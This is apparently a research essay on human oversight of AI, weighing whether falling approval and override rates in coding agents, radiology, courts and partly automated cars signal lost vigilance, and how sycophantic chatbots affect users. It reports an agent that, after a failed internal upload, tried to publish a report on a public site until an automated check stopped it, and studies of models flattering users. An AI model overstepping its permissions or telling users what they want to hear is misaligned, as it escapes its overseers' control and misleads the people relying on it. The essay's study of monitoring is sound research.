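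*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI had written the code, which suggests they weren't approving it without scrutiny. The paper also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review at all. Approval rates exclude these pull requests, so a team could stop reviewing most of its agents' code without its approval rate changing.

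### More automatic approval, more interruptions

A developer who approves more actions automatically may intervene more at other points. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users, even though they would seem to be giving up on oversight if judged by permission prompts alone. People with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

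Some of this rise may come from developers who would have pressed "deny" but, with the prompts off, have to interrupt instead. A high interruption rate is also some evidence that people are still watching, because they have to interrupt without being asked.

There are several reasons to treat this finding with caution. Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, and those with 750 sessions may never have resembled the average beginner. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such people may have switched off approval prompts in their first week. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

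People don't always interrupt an agent to correct it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Someone who interrupts out of impatience won't necessarily notice a security hole.

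The trend also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. The Decoder, a news site, summarised the result as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening "much more often". The per-turn rate nearly doubled, from 5% for beginners to 9% for experienced users, but the amount of work in a turn varies widely. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each message from a novice set off about five actions, and each message from an expert about twelve. That study defines expertise as knowledge of the task, not time spent with the tool, so its groups don't match the first study's exactly. If they did, beginners would interrupt once per 100 actions (5% ÷ 5) and experienced users 0.75 times (9% ÷ 12), a 25% fall per action despite the 80% rise per turn.

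Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The decline looks like justified trust. This is the only one of these records that pairs a decline in intervention with any measure of the agent's performance.

The doubling in the success rate alone can't show whether a 39% drop in interventions was too much or too little. A doubling from 10% to 20% would reduce failures by only a ninth, while a doubling from 40% to 80% would reduce them by two thirds. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions cover all of them. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so a flaw that neither the employee nor Claude noticed would count as a success. Such flaws should become more common if employees check less.

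These figures can also shift quickly when the mix of users changes. The 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users were part of the reason. A company that tracked only the overall figure could think its existing users had become more cautious again when it had only gained cautious beginners.

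### Approved commands and rejected plans

According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

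The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users click reflexively, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. It approves about 99% of the requests it receives, but in tests with artificial cases of an agent overstepping, it blocked about 90%. The products and requests differ, so one can't infer much from the gap between 97% and 99%, but a reviewer can clearly approve almost everything and still catch most of the dangerous cases. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

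One likely reason the same people reject so many plans is that plans cover things they want to control. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how often agents check in, reports a survey of 21 experienced users in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

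Plans are also easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in that file. A developer who approves it may be willing to object but not know there is anything to object to.

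Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not built anything yet. Developers can reject a plan over matters of taste, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they stop.

Reviewing an agent's plan carefully doesn't make up for approving its commands inattentively, because some dangerous actions arise only during the work. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A plan written beforehand probably wouldn't have mentioned the public site, since Claude turned to it only after the upload failed.

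### Records from outside Anthropic

Anthropic sells the product it studied, so independent logs are valuable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection, with almost 18,000 sessions from 589 developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back on the results of about 46% of their messages, counting softer objections, by correcting the agent, refusing its work or reporting that something was broken. Both rates stayed roughly level from January to September 2026. Over part of that period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. So developers handed much more of the coding to the agent but did not object noticeably less often.

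Interruptions were especially common just after an agent presented a plan. The step in which Claude Code finishes planning and asks to begin made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. This agrees with Anthropic's figures on rejected plans, and it comes from people outside the company.

The steady rates don't show that individuals stayed equally vigilant. The collection grew from 205 projects in April to 707 in September, so newcomers could have hidden a decline among earlier users. The logs also miss sessions in which a developer throws away everything the agent did, one of the strongest interventions available, because that work is never saved to the project. A language model identified the pushback, and it agreed with human judges on whether a message was pushback at all in about 79% of test cases.

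Baumann and colleagues have a rough measure of code quality, which the study of 400 reviewers lacked. They used a program to scan the code for known security weaknesses before and after each change. Changes introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written practically everything, compared with 0.15 when the developer and the agent had shared the writing. Yet developers pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session.

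This is a reason not to treat the number of interventions as a measure of protection. People can object constantly to how a page looks and still let security holes through. The comparison is limited because developers chose when to hand everything to the agent and may have done so for different kinds of software. A third of the weaknesses also came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside components. Even so, counting objections would have given the two groups the same rating.

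Records from other companies mostly describe how much people delegate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had submitted a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a conversation with one agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth for engagement.

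These figures matter because people in the flight simulator became complacent only when other tasks competed for their attention, and a developer running four agents has to divide their attention in much the same way. Longer tasks also put more work into each turn, so the interruption rate per turn can hold steady even as people interrupt less often for the amount of work done.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports a sharper change in Cursor's data. A measure of work accepted without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% within about a month. The newsletter describes this in one place as a share of AI-made changes and in another as a share of developers. These can differ widely, since a few heavy users can produce a large share of the changes. Even when code was accepted without a manual step, a colleague may have reviewed it later.

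However, the jump came around the release of two stronger models. Habituation should build gradually as each person gains experience, so it should appear later in people who started in March than in people who started in January. A sudden rise among everyone at once looks more like a response to the new models, whether or not they deserved the extra trust, or to a change in the software.

### Telling a shift from a loss

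Suppose a developer's agent makes 20 faulty edits a month. In January the developer reviews every edit at a prompt, keeps half an eye on the agent, and reads the pull request at the end. By June the prompts are off. Here are two ways June could turn out:

| | Stopped at prompt | Interrupted | Caught in code review | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| June, if oversight has shifted | 0 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
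| June, if oversight has weakened | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

In both versions of June, denials at the prompt disappear and interruptions at least double, so the rise in interruptions that Anthropic observed is compatible with either. Only the last column distinguishes them, and company logs usually don't include that information.

An investigator has to trace faults rather than count approvals and interruptions. For a random sample of finished work, the investigator would list the faults that remain and those that someone caught along the way, noting where each was caught. The share of all these faults that were caught is the catch rate for the whole process, and it should cover the same developers in both months being compared. An automatic scanner like the one Baumann and colleagues used could do part of this with little effort, but it would find only faults of known types.

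The auditor should also record when each mistake was caught. A developer who catches a bad edit in code review instead of at the approval prompt loses little, because the edit has not yet been merged. But if a command deletes a customer database, catching it an hour later is too late to be useful oversight. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API appeared to be irreversible. For those actions, checking afterward instead of beforehand weakens oversight even if the total number of catches stays the same.

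Neither method shows whether a developer who didn't interrupt was watching. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked where participants looked and logged their clicks and keystrokes while they worked with a coding agent. Some of the code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Few employers could or should track their staff's eyes, but software can at least record whether a developer opened the changed files. Planting faults would also help if some were placed where there is no approval prompt, so that developers could catch them only by interrupting the agent or reviewing its work.

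Product changes can mislead an investigator because they suddenly alter the approval record. With OpenAI's automated reviewer, sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. People now see only the requests the reviewer has refused, so a larger share of them should deserve rejection. A 97% approval rate for these requests would be much more worrying than the same rate for the old, mostly harmless ones.

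A change of this kind can also serve as an experiment. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large companies on its Enterprise plan still had to opt in. Users lost their prompts because the default changed, not because they had become careless, so an investigator could compare how interruptions, rejected pull requests and later repairs changed in the two groups over the following weeks. If people who used to check the agent's work at the prompt now check it later, interruptions and rejections should rise among those who lost the prompts, after allowing for the faults that the automated check now stops. If interruptions and rejections didn't rise but repairs did, the prompts had been more useful than the 97% suggests. The comparison would have to be quick, since Anthropic planned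 to extend the new default to the large companies within about a month.

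## Override records from hospitals, courts and cars

Hospitals and courts have longer records of people accepting or rejecting a machine's advice than are available for coding agents, which are so new that their logs seldom cover the same person for more than a year. Medical and court decisions can also lead to death or imprisonment, whereas a faulty code edit rarely injures anybody. Researchers have also filmed drivers for weeks at a time as they got used to partly automated cars.

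### Five years of scans for blood clots

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When doctors suspect one, they order a CT scan, and a radiologist searches hundreds of images for the clot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a large health system that gave its radiologists an AI to search the same images. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. The health system introduced the AI at eight sites at different times, from August 2019 to July 2022. The AI shows an orange alert if it finds a clot and a grey marker if it doesn't, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis either way.

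Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with its negative findings in 2–3% of cases throughout.

The fall from 30% to 12% could have happened in two very different ways. Suppose the AI reports a clot on 100 scans. If 12 of those reports are false alarms, radiologists may have begun by rejecting all 12 along with 18 correct findings, then learned to accept the correct ones, which would make their oversight perfect. If 30 are false alarms, radiologists may have begun by rejecting exactly those 30 and later accepted 18 of them. The share of false alarms they caught would then have fallen from 100% to 40%, leaving 18 patients wrongly diagnosed with a clot.

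Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer both learning and automation bias as explanations for the extra agreement with the AI, but they can't tell which is closer to the truth because they have no independent diagnosis to check the radiologist's report against. They add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI, to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so at least some of the extra agreement could have been an improvement.

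The AI could also have changed. The researchers say that its core functionality stayed the same while the interface improved, but they don't report its error rate by year. The AI flags 10.7% of scans, and the share of those findings that radiologists rejected fell by 18 percentage points. If only the radiologists changed, they should have begun diagnosing clots in about two more of every 100 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate showed no visible shift, but it varied between 7% and 14%, which is enough to hide a change of that size. The yearly rejection rates are also simple averages across sites, so a small site counts as much as a large one, and more sites joined over time.

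Patient deaths don't settle the question either. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI arrived. Deaths within a year were level, at 11.7% before and 11.8% after, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference more than five times its standard error. These are raw rates, and the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans, so the rise isn't good evidence that the AI did harm.

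Unchanged mortality would be weak evidence that oversight had not weakened. The fall in rejections changed the decision on only about 2% of scans. Even if all those decisions were wrong and each raised the patient's risk of dying by two percentage points, overall mortality would rise by 0.04 percentage points.

The scans that the AI cleared are a better place to look for complacency. A radiologist who stopped searching them would find fewer of the clots that the AI missed, much as the British mammography readers found fewer of the cancers their AI missed. The average rate stayed at 2–3%, which is somewhat reassuring, but the median radiologist's rate fell steeply over the years, so a few careful readers may have kept the average up.

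Repeat scans provide a little independent evidence. Judging by the percentages in the study, about 26 patients were scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected the AI's positive finding. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that about 8 of them had a clot and about 17 didn't. The eight may have had a clot that the first radiologist wrongly dismissed, or they may have developed a new one. The patients who returned are also unlikely to be typical of the hundreds who didn't.

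### Sceptics and enthusiasts

Radiologists differed widely in how often they overruled the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ranked them each year by the share of the AI's positive findings they rejected. At the 95th percentile, near the sceptical end, that share fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The median fell from about 20% to zero. The researchers suggest that the fall and rise among sceptical radiologists may reflect a period of excessive deference followed by a return to independent judgment.

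That would be encouraging, but chance could produce much the same figures. The AI flagged about 5,700 scans, or about 30 for each of the 187 radiologists active after it arrived, and many of them saw far fewer. If a group of radiologists all had the same long-run rejection rate of 12% and each saw four flagged scans in a year, about 60% of them would reject none and about 7% would reject at least half. The group's median rejection rate would be zero and its 95th percentile would be 50%, the same as the real figures for year five, even though everyone in it was equally sceptical.

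The percentiles also describe different people each year. The average radiologist read these scans in only about 20 separate months of the AI period, so the most sceptical radiologists in year five may not be the same people as in year one.

The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to see the image behind it. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of alerts rejected 9% of the AI's positive findings. The groups that did it for 8% and 45% of alerts each rejected 19%. The researchers suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypass the AI and trust their own reading, while the most engaged examine its evidence and find reasons to disagree. If so, the same override rate can come from either ignoring an AI or scrutinizing it.

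Tiredness had little visible effect on how often radiologists rejected positive findings. They rejected 18.5% on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### When tired clinicians reject more

A clerk who stops paying attention approves payments, so the override rate falls. But doctors who stop reading the pop-up alerts in electronic health records override more of them. When an alert warns a doctor that a prescribed drug interacts with another one, the quickest way to get on with the job is to dismiss it.

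This is usually called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for it. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. Desensitization could also make an AI system's overseer less responsive over months.

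One study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centers in and around New York. The records include almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further.

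The results support the overload explanation. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

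These comparisons are between clinicians, and those who get more reminders may have patients whose care is harder to fit into a checklist. To look for change over time, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from launch. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, showed an early peak and then a decline, and many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

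This is evidence against desensitization, but it covers only six reminders. The health centers had also used the same records system since 2003, so clinicians who saw thousands of reminders a year might have been desensitized to reminders in general long before a new one appeared. But in another study, which Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

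More recent studies also mostly find that alert volume and relevance matter. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. The nurses also reported being less vigilant, although a one-time survey can't show that the alerts were the cause. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. That looks more like a sensible reaction to bad timing than a habit built up over months.

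Staff can also switch alerts off, which leaves no overrides to count, just as when developers turn off permission prompts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Some nurses ignored alarms, and in some cases staff deliberately switched them off.

### The direction depends on the default

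To know which way fading attention will push the override rate, an investigator has to know which response takes the least effort. Call that response the default. If u is the share of cases that the overseer doesn't think about, and r is the override rate among the rest, then:

override rate = (1 − u) × r, if the default is to accept

override rate = (1 − u) × r + u, if the default is to dismiss

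A clerk who overrides 9.8% of payments when paying attention will override only 4.9% if he ignores half of them. A doctor who considers every alert might reasonably dismiss 60% of them as irrelevant. If the doctor starts dismissing half of the alerts unread, the override rate rises to 80%. A hospital that watched only for falling override rates would wrongly conclude that the doctor had become more independent.

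Even when we know the default, we need to know how good the machine is to interpret an override rate. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The rate probably fell because the alerts had improved.

The default response to an alert can also change. One proposed remedy for alert fatigue is to make clinicians justify each override of a serious alert. If typing the reason takes longer than changing the prescription, accepting the alert becomes the easy response, and inattentive doctors will then lower the override rate. Override rates from before and after such a change are therefore not directly comparable.

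A radiologist can ignore the orange alert and report what they see, which takes no extra work. But if they overrule the AI and the patient turns out to have a clot, the decision will be hard to defend. Habitually ignoring alerts therefore raises the rejection rate, and worrying about blame lowers it. The fall from 30% to 12% is especially hard to interpret because it isn't obvious whether accepting or rejecting an alert was the default. For scans that the AI cleared, the default is clearly to agree.

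### Judges who stopped using the score

Some courts give judges a risk score, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Most of these scores come from simple formulas based on facts such as age, charges and criminal record. For most judges, it is easiest to keep deciding as they always have.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. At first, the scores led to longer sentences for defendants who scored high and shorter ones for those who scored low. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less. Stevenson had earlier found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges gradually returned to their old habits after a risk tool was introduced.

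Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and risk scores and take the Virginia result as a reason to worry less about automation bias. The result does count against the idea that people always come to defer to machines, but a judge who no longer looks at the score isn't overseeing it. Judges' drift away from the scores fits the default rule, because in both places it was easy to return to the old way of deciding. That drift provides little evidence about what would happen if the tool's recommendation took effect unless a judge stopped it.

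Interviews have produced similar evidence. In research described in a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 23 judges and other legal officials said they routinely ignored a sentencing risk tool. According to the summary, studies of these tools tend to assume, without evidence, that people rely on them uncritically.

Fear of blame can make people more likely to follow a tool. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This is consistent with judges feeling safer when they can point to a recommendation if the defendant commits another crime. If that is the reason, judges might well override the tool less over the years without trusting it more.

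Courts have also produced a randomized field trial, which is rare in oversight research. According to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges received recommendations about pretrial release for only some of their decisions. Judges who received recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates were no different from the control group's, so neither following nor overriding the recommendations had a detectable effect on accuracy. The trial didn't test whether judges followed recommendations more or less often as they gained experience, and the reviewers call for studies that track overrides over time.

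A high override rate can be good or bad depending on the judge. In a study of 62 judges that the review describes, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were more likely to detain defendants who faced violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The court's decisions would therefore get worse if the better judges became less willing to override, but improve if the weaker ones did.

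### Drivers on camera

Partly automated cars steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. The car keeps driving unless the driver intervenes. Researchers film these drivers to measure their attention directly, instead of inferring it from overrides.

In Reagan, Teoh and colleagues' *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), 20 volunteers drove either a Land Rover or a Volvo for four weeks. Both cars had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead. The Volvo also had Pilot Assist, which adds steering. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling a phone, using the car's electronics or driving with both hands off the wheel. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get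 used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist after a month as at the beginning.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, then compared three groups of Volvo drivers, 29 people in all. Group A came from the earlier study, so only B and C are new evidence. This table shows how much of the time drivers were doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming:

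| | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. At first these drivers were less distracted with the automation than without it, perhaps because they were still wary. Manual driving serves as a comparison, because if people had merely relaxed in a borrowed car, their distraction should have risen as much when they drove it themselves.

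The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. In the last two weeks, the analyzed footage included only one hour of Pilot Assist use by group A and 0.6 hours by group B, so a few long meals at the wheel could change the percentages a lot. Group A's results were statistically consistent with no change in total distraction while using Pilot Assist. Group B's increase was statistically clear, but it came entirely from activities such as eating and grooming, while their use of phones and the car's controls fell.

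Group C was highly distracted from the start. These drivers used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first two weeks, compared with about two hours in each of the other groups, so they may have got used to it before the first measurement period ended. If so, hours of use are a better measure of exposure than calendar weeks. But group C's training had also stressed the system's benefits more, and Volvo had updated the software twice since group A took part. The first update kept the automatic steering on more continuously, and the second changed the warnings. Reagan and colleagues can't separate these possible causes.

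Another study shows that a warning sign can improve while attention gets worse. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot for a month. If Autopilot detects no force on the steering wheel, it flashes a message. If the driver doesn't respond, it adds sounds, and eventually slows the car and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

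Between the first week and the fourth, escalated alerts fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, while first alerts rose 26%, from 262 to 331. In the footage around those first alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became unpleasant. A carmaker that monitored only escalated alerts would wrongly conclude that drivers were becoming more careful.

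The footage covers only the seconds around each alert, so it doesn't show how drivers behaved the rest of the time. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts, which suggests that many were just holding it too lightly for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43%. Later alerts were therefore better evidence of inattention, so the increase in first alerts probably understates the change. The lockout figures are weaker evidence, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

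Nudging the wheel became the new effortless response. A nudge ended the alert whether or not the driver had looked at the road, and in about 3% of cases drivers did it with a knee. If an AI agent asks its overseer to click to show that they are awake, it could end up measuring the same kind of reflex.

The studies measured whether drivers were looking and had their hands free, which bears on whether they would notice a problem and be ready to respond, but doesn't show that they became less willing to take over. None of the studies staged a failure in the fourth week to test whether a driver who noticed it would act.

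### Getting more out of the records

The hospital records cover real patients over five years, which no laboratory study could match. But the right answers are unknown, the AI may have changed, and the radiologists have no obvious comparison group. The staggered rollout could help with the last two problems.

One site switched the AI on in July 2022, when radiologists at the largest site had been using it for almost three years. If both sites were running the same version that month, the AI was equally good at both. If rejections fell because the AI improved, radiologists at the new site would have started with a low rejection rate. If rejections fell because radiologists gained experience with the AI, those at the new site would have started near 30%, as the first sites did. The comparison would be imperfect because the new site had only 19 radiologists, some of whom may have already used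 the AI elsewhere in the health system. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the rollout to estimate how the AI affects radiologists' skill and patients' health.

Experience can bring either learning or complacency. To tell which, an investigator would need to know which scans really contained a clot, and specialists could find out by rereading a random sample blind. The share of false alarms among the AI's positive findings would be 12% if learning explains the fall from 30% to 12%, and 30% if complacency does. Rereading about 100 flagged scans would usually be enough to tell these apart.

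Checking the scans that the AI cleared would take far more work. If one in 200 contained a clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed, specialists would have to reread about 2,000 scans to find ten.

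## Studies of sycophantic AI and its effect on users' readiness to disagree

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user has already said and tends to agree with it, whereas the clot-finding AI shows every radiologist the same orange alert. Users who are often told they are right may come to trust the chatbot and become slower to correct it. Researchers have measured the agreement well and the trust fairly well, but they have done little to measure how often people then fail to overrule the AI when they should.

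### How approval becomes agreement

Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it, partly using people's judgments of its answers. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer a person would choose. The preference model's score is then used as the reward for training the language model further. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, agreement will earn a high score even though nobody asked for it.

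A mild taste for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose people see two equally accurate answers and choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time. The usual kind of preference model turns this into a score gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. In the standard theory, training then changes the odds of an agreeable answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model gave the agreeable answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of that answer rise from 1:1 to about 58:1, so the trained model gives it 98% of the time. Real training includes other rewards, some of which work against sycophancy.

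In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the new reward "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

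Preference models don't always encourage this so strongly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited the AI to take over a person's judgment, for example by telling them what to do. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and checked whether picking the ones the preference model scored highest produced more answers that took over the person's judgment. It made little difference, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged such answers nor weeded them out. The AI that graded the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

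### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. Their measure, the action endorsement rate, is the share of explicit verdicts that favor the user:

action endorsement rate = affirming answers ÷ (affirming answers + answers that explicitly don't affirm)

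In the study's headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The chart shows this as a difference from the human baseline, so it probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the user 47% of the time.

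The endorsement rate excludes answers that give no explicit verdict. The typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, or about 29%. A model could therefore have an endorsement rate of 87% and still be noncommittal most of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts were chosen because the community had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them, about the rate expected from random guessing. Distinguishing a bias towards the user from poor moral judgment would also require knowing how often the models side with posters judged blameless. The general advice questions are better evidence of a bias, because the models endorsed the person asking much more often than other people did.

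More recent models appear to be less sycophantic, at least by their developer's measurements. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures aren't comparable with the 51% on the Reddit posts, because every user in those posts was in the wrong.

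Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of other conversations. This matters for oversight because one way people check an AI is by questioning it. If a clerk asks whether a payment is a duplicate and the agent agrees that it is, the agent may be responding more to the clerk's tone than to the invoice.

Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations for training its next models. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles, so this step didn't depend on users' approval. The company then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which an earlier model had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data,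 because so much else had changed between the two models.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or preachy, had become slightly more common. Because a developer can reduce sycophancy by making a model disagree with everyone, tests of sycophancy need to include users who are right.

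### What a single exchange does to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would think they were wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with an AI that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

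| Effect of the sycophantic AI compared with the critical one | First imagined conflict study (804 people) | Second imagined conflict study (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. But participants' behavior changed as well as their ratings. When they wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

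Participants also preferred the AI that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They reported 6–8% more trust in its competence and 6–9% more in its integrity.

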